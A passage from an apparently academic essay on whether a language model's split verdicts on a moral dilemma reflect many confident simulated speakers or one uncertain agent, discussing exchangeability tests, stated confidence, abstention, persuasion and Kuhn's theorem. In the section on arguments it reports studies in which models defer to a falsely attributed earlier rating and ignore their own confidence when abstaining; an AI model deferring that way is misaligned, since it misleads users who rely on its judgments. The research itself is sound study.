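De Finetti's theorem extends to sequences in which only the previous answer and the counts of each kind of change matter. The hidden quantity is then a table of probabilities for moving from one answer to the next. Baker and colleagues trained a second transformer on sequences of this type. For these sequences, there is little reason to prefer the speaker account to one agent that influences itself. A supporter of the speaker account could say that each speaker has its own table, but each speaker's verdict would then depend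 on that speaker's previous verdict.

A finite sequence can be exchangeable without being a mixture of coins. Imagine an agent that aims to give exactly seven "permissible" answers in every ten. It behaves like someone who draws balls from Pólya's original ten without putting any back. The chance of two "permissible" answers in a row is

0.7 × 6/9 = 0.467

This is less than 0.49, so the answers are negatively correlated, with a covariance of −0.023. Every order of seven approvals and three objections is still equally likely. But no mixture of independent draws can give a negative covariance between repeats, because that covariance is the variance of q, which can't be negative. The sequence can't continue under the same rule, since the urn is empty after ten draws. In a long exchangeable sequence, any negative correlation between answers must be tiny.

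A clear negative correlation would therefore rule out both fixed speakers whose repeated answers are independent and an agent that draws each verdict afresh. It would suggest that the model was using its earlier answers to keep a balance, as some of Jenke and King's respondents may have done when they spread their votes between two candidates. Foglia and colleagues note that the covariance can be negative in theory, but in practice they use only its absolute value to indicate the model's ignorance. Doing this for moral verdicts would discard the negative sign, which counts against both simple accounts.

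### Tests on language models

Most tests of exchangeability in language models check one of its consequences, the martingale property. Given the answers so far, the probability that the next answer is "permissible" must equal the probability that any later answer is, averaged over what the model might say in between. In the urn with one added ball, the probability starts at 0.7. After one draw it is 8/11 with probability 0.7 and 7/11 with probability 0.3, which still averages to 0.7.

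The agent that tends to repeat its previous verdict violates the martingale property. After one "permissible", the chance of another is 94% for its next answer but 89% for the one after that. Passing the test wouldn't establish exchangeability, because some sequences have this property even though their order matters.

Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, all now old. In one experiment, they gave a model 50 yes/no outcomes from a process whose probability of "yes" was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and had it continue the sequence. They checked whether the average answer drifted, and whether each answer was as closely related to answers further along as to the next one. They compared the results with those of a standard Bayesian model.

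When the models generated 25 further results, most stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more common when they generated 100. When the results were numbers from a bell curve instead of yes/no, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both violated it in an experiment with short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases.

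Falck and colleagues concluded that these models don't learn from examples in a Bayesian way. The failures over long sequences are weaker evidence than the others because, as the researchers note, a small chance of departing from the correct rule at each step adds up. If that chance were 1%, a model would depart at least once in 63% of sequences of 100 answers. The experiments also gave the models data to continue, whereas in the hostage question the model must supply the verdict itself.

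Madden concludes that when simulating surveys, a model's predictions shouldn't depend on the order in which it generates its simulated respondents. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that failures of exchangeability rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but proposes measuring the size of the failure instead of treating it as pass or fail. This seems sensible for moral verdicts too, since a small effect of order would leave both accounts roughly as plausible as before.

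*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test needed for the hostage case. Kim and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one context. They could calculate the probability of every option at each step rather than estimate it from samples. On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities shifted over about the first five answers and then stabilized. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

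They reduced the early drift by starting the sequence with five "seed" answers, which they sampled separately by asking the question in the ordinary way. This is a version of the inserted-answer procedure. On the hostage question, five seeds would include both verdicts about 83% of the time, and no single confident speaker could have given both. A model that then continued with a stable mixture of verdicts would be hard to describe as a confident speaker, at least in that conversation. But the seeds might only have shown the model that the task was to produce varied answers.

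Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to make their early predictions match their later ones, which greatly reduced the drift. So a developer can train a model to be more consistent in this respect without giving it a population of speakers or a credence about the question.

The format of these experiments strongly affects the answers. On one set of commonsense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% when the researchers based its answer on a long series of repeats without seeds. With five seeds, its accuracy returned to 78%. The instructions for repeated answering included a sample output with varied letters, which might have encouraged variety even where the model clearly favored one answer. If the format has a similar effect on the hostage question, the 70/30 split from separate conversations might not appear in repeated answers, and the distribution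 of q would then describe a different task.

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) tests transformers trained to choose between actions with uncertain rewards. The researchers generate many continuations from the same starting text, record how much the probability of each action changes, and check whether the average changes are zero. A researcher could run the same test on the probability of "permissible" after several repeats of the hostage question. No published test of exchangeability seems to have used moral dilemmas.

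## Can confidence, hedging and response to stakes separate them?

Besides giving a verdict, a model can rate its own confidence, hedge, decline to choose, or change its answer when the stakes rise or someone argues with it. We treat these as signs of doubt in people, so they might reveal an uncertain agent where counts of verdicts cannot.

### Stated confidence

Suppose a researcher asks a model to answer the hostage question and to say, in the same reply, how likely its verdict is to be right. Confident speakers should answer close to 100% after either verdict. An uncertain agent with a credence of 0.7 that the act is permissible should answer 70% after "permissible". If it draws a fresh verdict each time, it should answer 30% after "impermissible". An agent that draws one theory per conversation and follows it is harder to predict. It would answer near 100% if it judged the verdict by that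 theory, and 70% or 30% if it took its doubts about the theory into account.

The researcher could also skip the verdict and ask only for the probability that the killing is permissible. If speakers produce the replies, about 700 of 1,000 should put it near 100% and about 300 near 0%. An uncertain agent should write about 70% every time. Both sets of replies average 70%, but the standard deviation is about 46 percentage points for the speakers and close to zero for the agent.

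*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) had eight models rate 78 moral dilemmas from 1 (strongly prefer option A) to 7 (strongly prefer option B). On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common rating for a dilemma about 98% of the time, and these most common ratings were spread evenly over the scale. Speakers with firm and opposite opinions would mostly give 1s and 7s, so steady middling ratings look more like one moderate judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 favored the ends of the scale more than any other model, but gave its most common rating only about 69% of the time. These averages don't show whether its other ratings were one step away or at the opposite end, which would better fit speakers who disagree. A rating of 4 is also ambiguous, because a judge can be unsure which option is better or certain that the two are equally good.

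Direct ratings of confidence are less encouraging. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever or something similar kills one person and saves five. Nineteen replies recommended intervening, one recommended doing nothing, and 11 made no clear recommendation. All 31 gave a confidence rating of at least 6 out of 10. The four lowest ratings, of 6 and 7, all came from replies without a recommendation, so the ratings carried some information. But the other seven replies without a recommendation gave ratings of 8 or 9, as did the replies that took a side. The researchers kept only one reply per version, so we can't compare the model's confidence in opposite verdicts on the same version.

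It is also unclear what such a rating measures. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a factual question and rate their confidence, then later decide whether to send the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the typical gap between predicting the decision and predicting correctness was 0.13 for ratings in words and 0.02 for token probabilities. A high rating therefore seems to partly reflect a readiness to stand behind an answer. An uncertain agent that has just committed to "impermissible" might have that readiness too.

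Developers can also train a model to sound more or less sure. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels, and rewarded the arguments that the model judged to be better. Indirect, hedged replies to people seeking advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2% when the model scored its own replies, but a larger model scored the same replies and found a drop of only about 11 percentage points. The training didn't improve the model's judgment. It matched fables with their morals slightly less often than before, and it still tended to side with whichever party to a conflict was telling the story. Four examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced indirect replies to 0.1%.

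A confident tone on both sides of the hostage question would fit confident speakers, but it would fit an uncertain agent trained to sound confident equally well. Hedging on both sides is slightly better evidence of doubt, since confident speakers have no reason to hedge. But a developer who wanted cautious answers to moral questions could have trained the model to hedge.

### A safe third option

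Actions may be harder to explain away than tone. Suppose the model must choose whether to act, and acting is worth +10 if it is permissible and −50 if it is wrong. Abstaining is worth 0 either way. For an agent with a credence of 0.7, the expected value of acting is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8

An uncertain agent that maximizes expected value abstains in all 1,000 conversations, although it would call the act permissible in 700 of them. Confident speakers still split 70/30, because those who approve expect a sure gain of 10 and act, while those who object expect a sure loss of 50 and abstain.

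Varying the loss from a wrong act makes the contrast sharper. The agent should act while that loss is below 10 × 0.7 / 0.3, or about 23, and stop abruptly once the loss is higher.

| Cost if the act is wrong | Expected value of acting, for the agent | Agent acts | Confident speakers act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +5.5 | 100% | 70% |
| 20 | +1 | 100% | 70% |
| 25 | −0.5 | 0% | 70% |
| 50 | −8 | 0% | 70% |

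The two accounts differ more in their predictions about response to stakes than about any other behavior discussed here, but the difference depends on how the agent handles moral uncertainty. *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in several languages, lists choosing the most probable answer and maximizing expected value as separate approaches. An agent that follows only the theory it considers most probable ignores the 0.3 probability it gives to the theory that forbids the act. It expects a gain of 10 and acts every time, however large the loss would be if the other theory were true.

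Like an agent that follows the best-guess rule, this one can't produce the original 70/30 split unless its favorite theory changes between conversations. It would then act in 70% of conversations and abstain in 30%, just as confident speakers would. The same is true of an agent that draws one theory at random for each conversation. An agent that only tries to avoid the worst outcome would abstain even with a credence of 0.99 in a theory that favors acting. Offering a safe option can therefore reveal an agent that weighs its doubts against the stakes, but not every agent that has doubts.

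The account of the agent also requires it to draw verdicts at random when someone asks for an opinion but calculate carefully when someone asks it to act. These behaviors are in tension, though not impossible to combine, since the plain question attaches no penalty to a wrong answer. But combining them is an extra assumption, and someone who doubts it could keep believing in an uncertain agent whatever the test found.

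The hostage case would need changes, because refusing to kill the leader lets the hostages die, and many people wouldn't count that as safe. The researcher could add a negotiator who is certain to free everyone by tomorrow, so that killing the leader would only spare the hostages a night of captivity. This changes the moral question, so the researcher would have to measure the verdict frequency again.

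### Do models abstain when they should?

Language models handle this kind of choice badly on factual questions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty ranging from 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of P points, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least P / (1 + P). A penalty of 5 gives the same threshold as the example above, about 83%, and a penalty of 100 gives 99%.

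The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. On very difficult exam questions with penalties of at least 10, where the threshold for answering is 91% or more, the models' average stated confidence ranged from 51% to 94%. The best model's decisions agreed with its stated confidence 62% of the time, and the worst model's did 12% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. When the researchers made the decisions instead, by applying the threshold to each model's stated confidence, every model's score improved.

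These results make one outcome of the moral test hard to interpret. If a model kept acting in 70% of conversations as the loss grew, either confident speakers or a trained habit of answering regardless of doubt would explain it, and the factual results suggest such a habit. Stronger models may do better, since six of the ten tested were small or fast versions of their families. In the earlier comparison of stated probabilities with actions, the strongest model came closest to switching at the threshold in its instructions.

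A model might also abstain every time simply because one option involves a killing. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) reports that language models strongly reject instrumental harm, which means harming someone as a means to a greater good. The researcher can test this explanation by making the loss small. An agent that weighs its doubts should then act, while a model that avoids all killing should still abstain.

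Nobody seems to have published a moral version of this test, which would vary only how bad a moral error would be. The closest studies change the facts of the dilemma. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), six models decided whether to report a crime. They reported serious crimes more often than minor ones, and strangers more often than relatives. But a witness has better reasons to report a serious crime, so even someone with no moral doubts might respond this way.

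A crowd can also respond to stakes. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) includes human votes on a series of trolley problems. When pulling the lever would kill one person and save five, 73% of about 15 million votes favored pulling it. When it would kill four to save five, 68% did. If each voter has a firm limit on what they will accept, a change in the stakes crosses some voters' limits but not others', so the share who favor pulling changes gradually.

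A formula in Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows how exact the resemblance can be. Huang first measured how strongly a model favored one side of a dilemma, using graded ratings from −1 to 1, and then modeled its forced choices. Leaving out the effect of the question's wording, the probability of choosing a side is

1 / (1 + e^(−θ/s))

where θ is the strength of the preference and s describes how gradually choices change as the preference grows. With θ = 0.2, the probability is 88% if s is 0.1 but only 60% if s is 0.5. Huang calls s "decisiveness", although a larger value means a less decisive model.

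The curve could equally describe one agent who hesitates when a dilemma is close or a crowd of firm speakers, each with a different limit. If the limits follow a logistic distribution with the same s, the same formula gives the share of speakers who choose that side. A gradual response to stakes is therefore compatible with both accounts. Only a sudden change, from acting in nearly all conversations to abstaining in nearly all, would count strongly against the idea of speakers who are sure of opposite verdicts.

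### An "undecided" option

A simpler approach is to let the model decline to choose. Confident speakers should ignore the option, and one might expect an uncertain agent to use it often.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* provides the most direct evidence. People and models read 14 scenarios and chose which of the two patients in each should receive a kidney. People went against the majority's choice in 17.3% of their answers, compared with 0.2% for Llama-3.3-70B and 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the least uniform of the models. When the researchers added the option of a coin flip, people used it across most of the scenarios. The models tended not to use it, though Claude 3.5 Haiku was again the main exception.

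The researchers replaced the coin flip with four alternatives: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, the patients are too similar, or "I need more information". Models rarely chose any of these, so the wording of the option wasn't the main problem, although it made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The models' reluctance to flip a coin is little evidence against an uncertain agent, because such an agent would rarely have reason to flip one. If it cares only about choosing the better patient and has a credence of 0.7 in its favorite, that choice is right with probability 0.7, while a coin flip is right with probability 0.5. Flipping makes sense only if its credence is very close to 0.5. Someone who is certain that both patients have equal claims, on the other hand, might flip a coin because it is fair. Asking for more information is a better sign of doubt,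 provided that waiting does little harm. The models are reluctant to do even that, which is harder to reconcile with an agent that recognizes its own doubt. But this only weakly supports confident speakers, because the models' verdicts hardly split.

Training can change how often a model chooses to flip a coin without teaching it when to do so. The researchers trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. None of the models had flipped a coin before training, but they often did afterwards. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. If a model had learned indecision in this way, the frequency of its coin flips would be weak evidence about its own doubt.

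The format of the question also has a large effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models forum dilemmas without any instructions, 21% of the replies contained no verdict. When they told the models to choose a verdict, the figure was at most 2%, even though the models were allowed to answer that more information was needed. Models may therefore express indecision more readily in their own words than by choosing it from a list.

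Huang's free-text method would suit a test of the hostage question. A model writes its decision in its own words, and a second model sorts the reply into one side, the other side or "no clear commitment". Two families of models agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both sorted. The preferences in these free-text decisions also correlated with the graded ratings, typically at 0.87.

The method also avoids treating a preference for a certain word as doubt. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended strongly to answer "no", both when Huang asked whether it approved of something and when Huang asked whether it opposed the same thing. This tendency came almost entirely from the word itself and its position in the list of options, though a person who said no to both questions would seem undecided.

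A researcher could use this method on the hostage question in 1,000 new conversations. If the model split 70/30 when forced to choose but gave no firm verdict in any of the 1,000 replies, confident speakers would be a poor explanation. If it still gave 700 firm approvals and 300 firm objections, anyone who favors the uncertain-agent explanation would have to explain why the model didn't express its doubts, for example by pointing to a trained habit of giving clear advice.

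### Arguments and rewording

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports that participants who began with less confidence were much more likely to change their moral verdicts. The odds of a change fell by about 85% with each extra point on the study's confidence scale. If a model's split verdicts express doubt, its verdict should be easiest to change on the dilemmas where its verdicts split.

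The forum dilemmas in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study showed this pattern. The correlation between the entropy of a model's verdicts and how often edits to the story changed them ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. (Their abstract gives a higher range, from 0.37 to 0.71. The lower figures come from a test in which they calculated the entropy from 14 runs and compared the edited versions with a separate run, so that no run counted towards both measures.)

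Part of this correlation would appear even if the edits did nothing. If the model's probability of approving stays at 0.7, two verdicts will differ 42% of the time. At 0.99, they will differ 2% of the time. On van Nuenen and Sachdeva's scale, an entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 65/35 between two verdicts, so chance alone would change the verdict 45% of the time. Their fitted rates at that entropy were between 35% and 55%, so repeated sampling could explain all the changes for the most divided dilemmas. The edits clearly mattered more where the model was steady. At an entropy of 0.05, chance would change the verdict about 3% of the time, while the fitted rates were 15% to 25%.

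Real effects of rewording don't distinguish the accounts either. Suppose an edit halves the odds of "permissible". An approval rate of 70% would fall to 54%, but a rate of 99% would fall only to 98%. On the uncertain-agent account, the edit is evidence that lowers the agent's credence. On the confident-speakers account, it halves the odds of getting an approving speaker rather than an objecting one, without changing any speaker's mind. Both accounts predict the same shifts, which are largest for evenly split dilemmas.

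Retelling a story from a different point of view had the largest effect of any edit, changing 24.3% of verdicts, compared with 7.5% for small changes of detail. Either many speakers or one uncertain agent could produce this result. A formal third-person account might suggest a different kind of speaker, or it might lead a single agent to notice different things about the conflict.

Arguing with the model after it has given a verdict should be more informative. By then it should have settled on one speaker, and a confident speaker shouldn't change its verdict easily. Wang and Koch ran a version of this test by reminding models of their earlier rating on the seven-point scale and giving them an argument for another rating. When the new rating was at most two points away, the models typically moved 30% to 50% of the distance towards it, but they moved only 7% to 24% when it was at least four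 points away.

Partial movement looks like an agent adjusting its opinion, and it is evidence against speakers with fixed opinions. But these figures are averages over a model's possible ratings, so a movement of 50% could mean that every reply moves halfway, or that half the replies move all the way and the rest don't move. At long distances, the models put almost no probability on the exact rating in the argument, so few replies moved all the way.

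The results also weaken the link between doubt and persuasion. If the spread of a model's ratings expressed doubt, more concentrated ratings should have been harder to shift. After controlling for distance and for how extreme the initial rating was, Wang and Koch found this effect to be significant in DeepSeek-V3.2, but not in GPT-4o, Phi-4 or Qwen-2.5.

Social pressure is another explanation for changed answers. Wang and Koch falsely told models that they had previously given a certain rating. GPT-4o then preferred the false rating to its real favorite in about 90% of trials, but in only 17% when the researchers attributed the same rating to another AI. GPT-5.4 preferred its supposed earlier rating in only about 12% of trials. A model that changes its answer may thus be deferring to someone, and one that keeps its answer may be trying to be consistent with what it said earlier, however much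 or little it doubts its view of the dilemma.

A better test would measure repeated verdicts, stated confidence and resistance to arguments on the same dilemmas. If the model is one uncertain agent, its confidence and resistance should both fall as its sampled verdicts approach an even split. If it is many confident speakers, both should stay high even on evenly split dilemmas. No published study seems to compare stated confidence with repeated verdicts on moral dilemmas, although doing so would take only a few thousand conversations.

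### The predictions side by side

The uncertain agent in this table draws a new verdict each time, reports its credence honestly and maximizes expected value when it acts. An agent that draws one theory per conversation and treats it as certain would behave like the confident speakers in every row. Speakers who are unsure could behave more like the table's uncertain agent.

| Behavior | Confident speakers | Uncertain agent, credence 0.7 | Main rival explanation |
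|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated after a verdict | Near 100% on both sides | 70% after "permissible", 30% after "impermissible" | A tone learned in training |
| Probability of "permissible", asked without a verdict | Near 100% in 70% of replies, near 0% in the rest | About 70% in every reply | A habit of giving moderate or extreme numbers |
| Safe option, with a loss of 50 if acting is wrong | 70% act, 30% abstain | All abstain | A habit of always answering, or an aversion to harm |
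| Safe option, with a loss of 5 | 70% act, 30% abstain | All act | The same |
| Option to ask for more information | Rarely used | Often used if waiting costs little | Training to give clear advice or to avoid verdicts |
| Rewording the dilemma | Evenly split dilemmas change most | Evenly split dilemmas change most | Chance differences between samples |
| An argument against the model's verdict | Verdict rarely changes | Verdict often changes | Deference to others, or consistency with earlier words |

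## Could any behavioural data settle the matter?

The tests in the last section can separate simple versions of the two accounts, but a result from game theory limits what any such test can show. For every way a model could behave in a conversation, there is a set of speakers with fixed answers who would behave exactly the same way.

### Kuhn's theorem

In 1953, Harold Kuhn compared two ways of playing a game at random. In a mixed strategy, the player randomly picks one complete plan before the game begins. In a behavior strategy, the player instead randomizes at each move. Kuhn proved that if players remember their own moves and everything they have seen, then for any strategy of one kind, there is a strategy of the other kind that gives every possible course of the game the same probability.

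A conversation is a game of this sort if we count the researcher's questions and the model's verdicts as moves. Confident speakers correspond to a mixed strategy, because drawing a speaker settles every answer in advance. An uncertain agent that draws each verdict only when asked corresponds to a behavior strategy.

Suppose the researcher asks about killing the gang's leader and then about torturing a gang member. The model can face three situations: the killing question, the torture question after permitting the killing, and the torture question after forbidding it. A complete plan specifies an answer for each, so there are eight possible plans.

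Suppose an uncertain agent permits the killing with probability 0.7. It permits torture with probability 0.9 if it permitted the killing and 0.2 if it did not. We can find a matching set of speakers by multiplying the probabilities of the three answers in each plan.

| Killing | Torture, after permitting the killing | Torture, after forbidding the killing | Share of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 12.6% |
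| Yes | Yes | No | 50.4% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1.4% |
| Yes | No | No | 5.6% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 5.4% |
| No | Yes | No | 21.6% |
| No | No | Yes | 0.6% |
| No | No | No | 2.4% |

In an actual conversation, speakers of the first two kinds cannot be told apart, because both permit the killing and never face the situation in the third column. Together they permit both acts in 63% of conversations, and so does the agent (0.7 × 0.9). The rates for the other combinations also match.

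We can construct an agent that matches a group of speakers just as easily. Suppose 50% of speakers permit both the killing and the torture, 20% permit only the killing and 30% permit neither. An agent reproduces this distribution of answers if it permits the killing with probability 0.7, permits torture with probability 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71 after permitting the killing, and never permits torture after forbidding the killing.

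With Kuhn's theorem, one set of speakers is enough for all possible conversations, whereas the earlier argument, which gave each pattern of verdicts its own speaker, required a new set for every battery. According to the textbook *Game Theory* (2015), the equivalence holds whatever strategies the other players use, so the researcher may choose each question based on the previous answer. It also holds if the researcher raises the stakes, argues or asks for a confidence rating, because these are moves in the game too.

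Inserting answers doesn't distinguish many confident speakers from one uncertain agent either. If the researcher writes "impermissible" as the first verdict, the shares in the table imply that 20% of speakers will permit torture, which is also the figure for the agent.

### What the theorem assumes

Game theorists call the required kind of memory perfect recall. The theorem, as stated in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025), is that every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavior strategy if and only if the game has perfect recall. A language model normally meets this condition within one conversation because it can read the whole transcript.

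Confident speakers and an uncertain model would produce different patterns of verdicts if a chat service deleted part of the transcript. Suppose the service removes the killing question and its verdict before the researcher asks about torture. Speakers whose firm opinion on killing always matches their opinion on torture would still permit both acts 70% of the time. A model that approves of each act with probability 0.7 and can't see its first verdict would permit both only 49% of the time. But a language model can use only the text that remains, so it would produce the 49% whether or not it simulates speakers.

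A model also keeps no memory from one new conversation to the next. *Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, part of Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's game theory course, describes a player who sends two proxies into a game with the same strategy, neither of whom knows whether the other has already arrived. The 1,000 hostage samples are like 1,000 such proxies. If they all followed one plan drawn in advance, they would all give the same verdict. On the confident-speakers account, a new speaker must therefore be drawn for each conversation, and the theorem applies to each conversation separately.

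The theorem also concerns what players do and leaves open which strategy they would prefer. Aryal and Stauber (2014), in *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*, consider players who can't settle on a single probability for what others will do and judge each strategy by its worst case. The choice between mixed and behavior strategies can matter to these players, even though matching strategies still lead to the same outcomes. An agent with no definite credence in any moral theory might be such a player, but some set of speakers would still match its transcripts.

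The theorem is not about minds. It doesn't involve credences, and a mixed strategy belongs to one player, not a crowd. An uncertain agent that draws one moral theory per conversation is also using a mixed strategy. For language models, the theorem implies that transcripts can't show whether the random choice happened all at once or step by step. To conclude that the two accounts are indistinguishable, we must also assume that any plan can count as a speaker and any set of probabilities as an agent's indecision.

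That assumption is generous. The most common speaker in the table permits torture only after permitting the killing. For 74% of the speakers, the opinion on torture depends on the earlier verdict, and few people would call such an opinion a firm moral view. With ten yes/no questions in a fixed order, a plan must give an answer for each of 1,023 situations, and the number of possible plans has 308 digits.

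### Versions that could fail

Both accounts become testable if their supporters give up some of this freedom. They could require each speaker's opinions to stay the same regardless of what came earlier in the conversation. To match the agent's answers in the original order, 63% of such speakers would have to permit both acts, 7% only the killing, 6% only torture and 24% neither. So 69% would permit torture, even if the researcher asked about torture first or inserted "impermissible" as the first verdict. The agent would permit torture only 20% of the time after the inserted verdict, so speakers with fixed opinions could not explain its behavior.

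A less rigid version allows only a few speakers, assigns each a named moral theory and keeps their shares the same from one battery to the next. Suppose a researcher estimates from a first battery that the model's verdicts follow a theory based on the best outcome in 70% of conversations, one based on strict prohibitions in 20% and one based on consent in 10%. The researcher then asks two new questions. May a doctor kill an unwilling patient to save five others with the patient's organs? May a volunteer die by donating their heart to save a surgeon who will save many others? The first theory permits both, the second permits neither, and the third permits only the volunteer's sacrifice.

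| Verdicts on the new questions | Three theories, same shares | Independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both permissible | 70% | 56% |
| Only the volunteer's sacrifice permissible | 10% | 24% |
| Only killing the patient permissible | 0% | 14% |
| Both impermissible | 20% | 6% |

The researcher has already fixed the shares, so only a small allowance for slips can still be adjusted in this prediction. A supporter could object that the new questions attract different speakers. To guard against this, the researcher could open every conversation with the killing question and flip a coin after the verdict to decide which battery follows. The coin flip can't affect the verdict that came before it, so the shares must be the same in both groups up to that point. About a third of the conversations that begin with "impermissible" should then follow the consent theory in either battery. If they don't,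 the later questions must be changing the speakers, which would count against the claim that each conversation has one lasting speaker.

The uncertain-agent account needs limits too. If an agent has a credence of 0.7 and a stated linking rule, that number should explain how often it approves, what probability it reports and how large a possible loss makes it stop acting. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts the best-guess rule for cases where only the answer's correctness matters. It also checks whether a model's confidence on related questions fits any coherent set of credences. In the hostage case, an agent with a credence of 0.7 that each act is permissible must have a credence of at least 0.4 that both are. If it reported 0.2, no coherent set of credences could match all three numbers.

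Results so far give little support to the idea that a language model is an ideally rational agent. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research from 2025 suggesting that models can't report credences that satisfy basic axioms of probability. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models became less confident when the prompt contained irrelevant evidence and responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence.

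But people's stated probabilities often violate the probability axioms too. The speaker in the satirical blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* makes this point to an audience that won't let anyone use the word "beliefs" for a language model. An uncertain agent could be as inconsistent as a person, but the more inconsistency we allow, the less the uncertain-agent account predicts.

### A reason to believe, or only to use?

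If the three theories predicted the second battery well, that would be strong evidence against an agent that drew each verdict independently. It would also favor a simple account over one with a separate probability for each of 1,023 situations, because the simple account's predictions could easily have been wrong.

BIC gives the same score to a model with three speakers and a model with one agent that draws a theory at the start of each conversation, because both have three adjustable numbers and predict the same answers to every battery. The second model is no simpler for having only one agent, since that agent has to contain the same three theories.

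Someone who only wants to predict a model's advice can use whichever description is more convenient. Game theorists do this with Kuhn's two kinds of strategy, and *Game Theory* uses only behavior strategies after stating the equivalence. When both descriptions predict well, that is a reason to believe what they have in common, which here is that something links the verdicts in three bundles.

Some philosophers think success can support more than that. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many conditions. The squirrel's goals and sense of location explain all the cases, while an explanation based on individual nerve cells would differ from case to case. If a moral theory similarly explained a model's verdicts in many settings, we would have some reason to think that the model represents the theory.

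Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine a similar argument for credences. A model can navigate a simulated space from text alone, and perhaps the best explanation is that it has degrees of confidence about the layout. Keeling and Street think this conclusion is premature, because statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability. Similarly, a model might give consistent moral verdicts because consistent moral writing is common in its training data.

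### Is there a fact to find?

Some philosophers think that what a system believes and wants depends only on how it would behave. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that for interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that make sense as rational given those beliefs and desires. In Dennett's view, any system whose behavior we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". If the two accounts made equally good sense of everything a model would ever do, an interpretationist could conclude that neither is truer than the other.

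However, one account may make better sense of the verdicts than the other. An agent that matches its verdicts to a credence of 0.7 is right less often than one that always gives its best guess, so it looks somewhat irrational. On the other account, each of the 700 firm supporters and 300 firm opponents looks rational. An interpretationist might therefore prefer the account with many speakers, though it means treating one computer program as many believers.

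The answer also depends on what we are interpreting. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to "quasi-agents" tied to particular conversations and their memory, rather than to the model in the abstract. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that quasi-belief is defined the way an interpretationist defines belief, but without the claim that it is real belief.

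On this view, the hostage experiment involves 1,000 quasi-agents, however their answers are distributed. Unlike 1,000 members of the public, they all start in the same state. It is then easy to say whether there is one agent or many, but harder to say whether each quasi-agent is sure of its verdict. That depends on how it would respond to further questions, which a one-word conversation doesn't test.

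DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the alternative that a model is a cultural technology like a printing press, whose text gets its meaning from the people who wrote the original material. They defend this view up to a point, then argue that it has trouble with cases in which models seem to refer to new things. A library is not uncertain because its books disagree, and if this view were right about the hostage answers, the 70/30 split would likewise come from neither many confident speakers nor one uncertain agent.

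### Taking credences literally

Keeling and Street, by contrast, argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model usually mean it literally, as a claim about the same kind of mental state that people have. They think it plausible that models have such states, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that current methods would measure them correctly even if the states existed.

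Keeling and Street contrast this literal reading with the one common in economics, where a credence is a number we calculate from an agent's choices. On the economists' reading, an agent that stopped acting once the possible loss passed 23 points would have a credence of about 0.7, and there would be nothing more to discover. They reply that researchers attribute credences to models to explain how the models work, and a number calculated from choices can't explain that.

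Keeling and Street include verdict frequency itself among the methods they examine. The reason they offer for treating temperature 1 as special is that developers typically use it in training, so it gives the probabilities that training shaped. They also recommend turning off settings that remove unlikely tokens. One common setting, top-p, limits sampling to the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, "permissible" would be the only token left in the hostage case, and all 1,000 verdicts would agree. A linking rule assumes that some mechanism makes a model's credences show up in its answer frequencies, but Keeling and Street see no established mechanism that would do this, even with the right settings.

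Another difficulty is that a model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are pieces of text, whereas a credence is about a claim. Keeling and Street consider three ways to convert token probabilities into credences. Suppose a model gives "permissible" a probability of 0.60, "allowed" 0.05, "impermissible" 0.28, "probably" 0.05 and irrelevant words 0.02.

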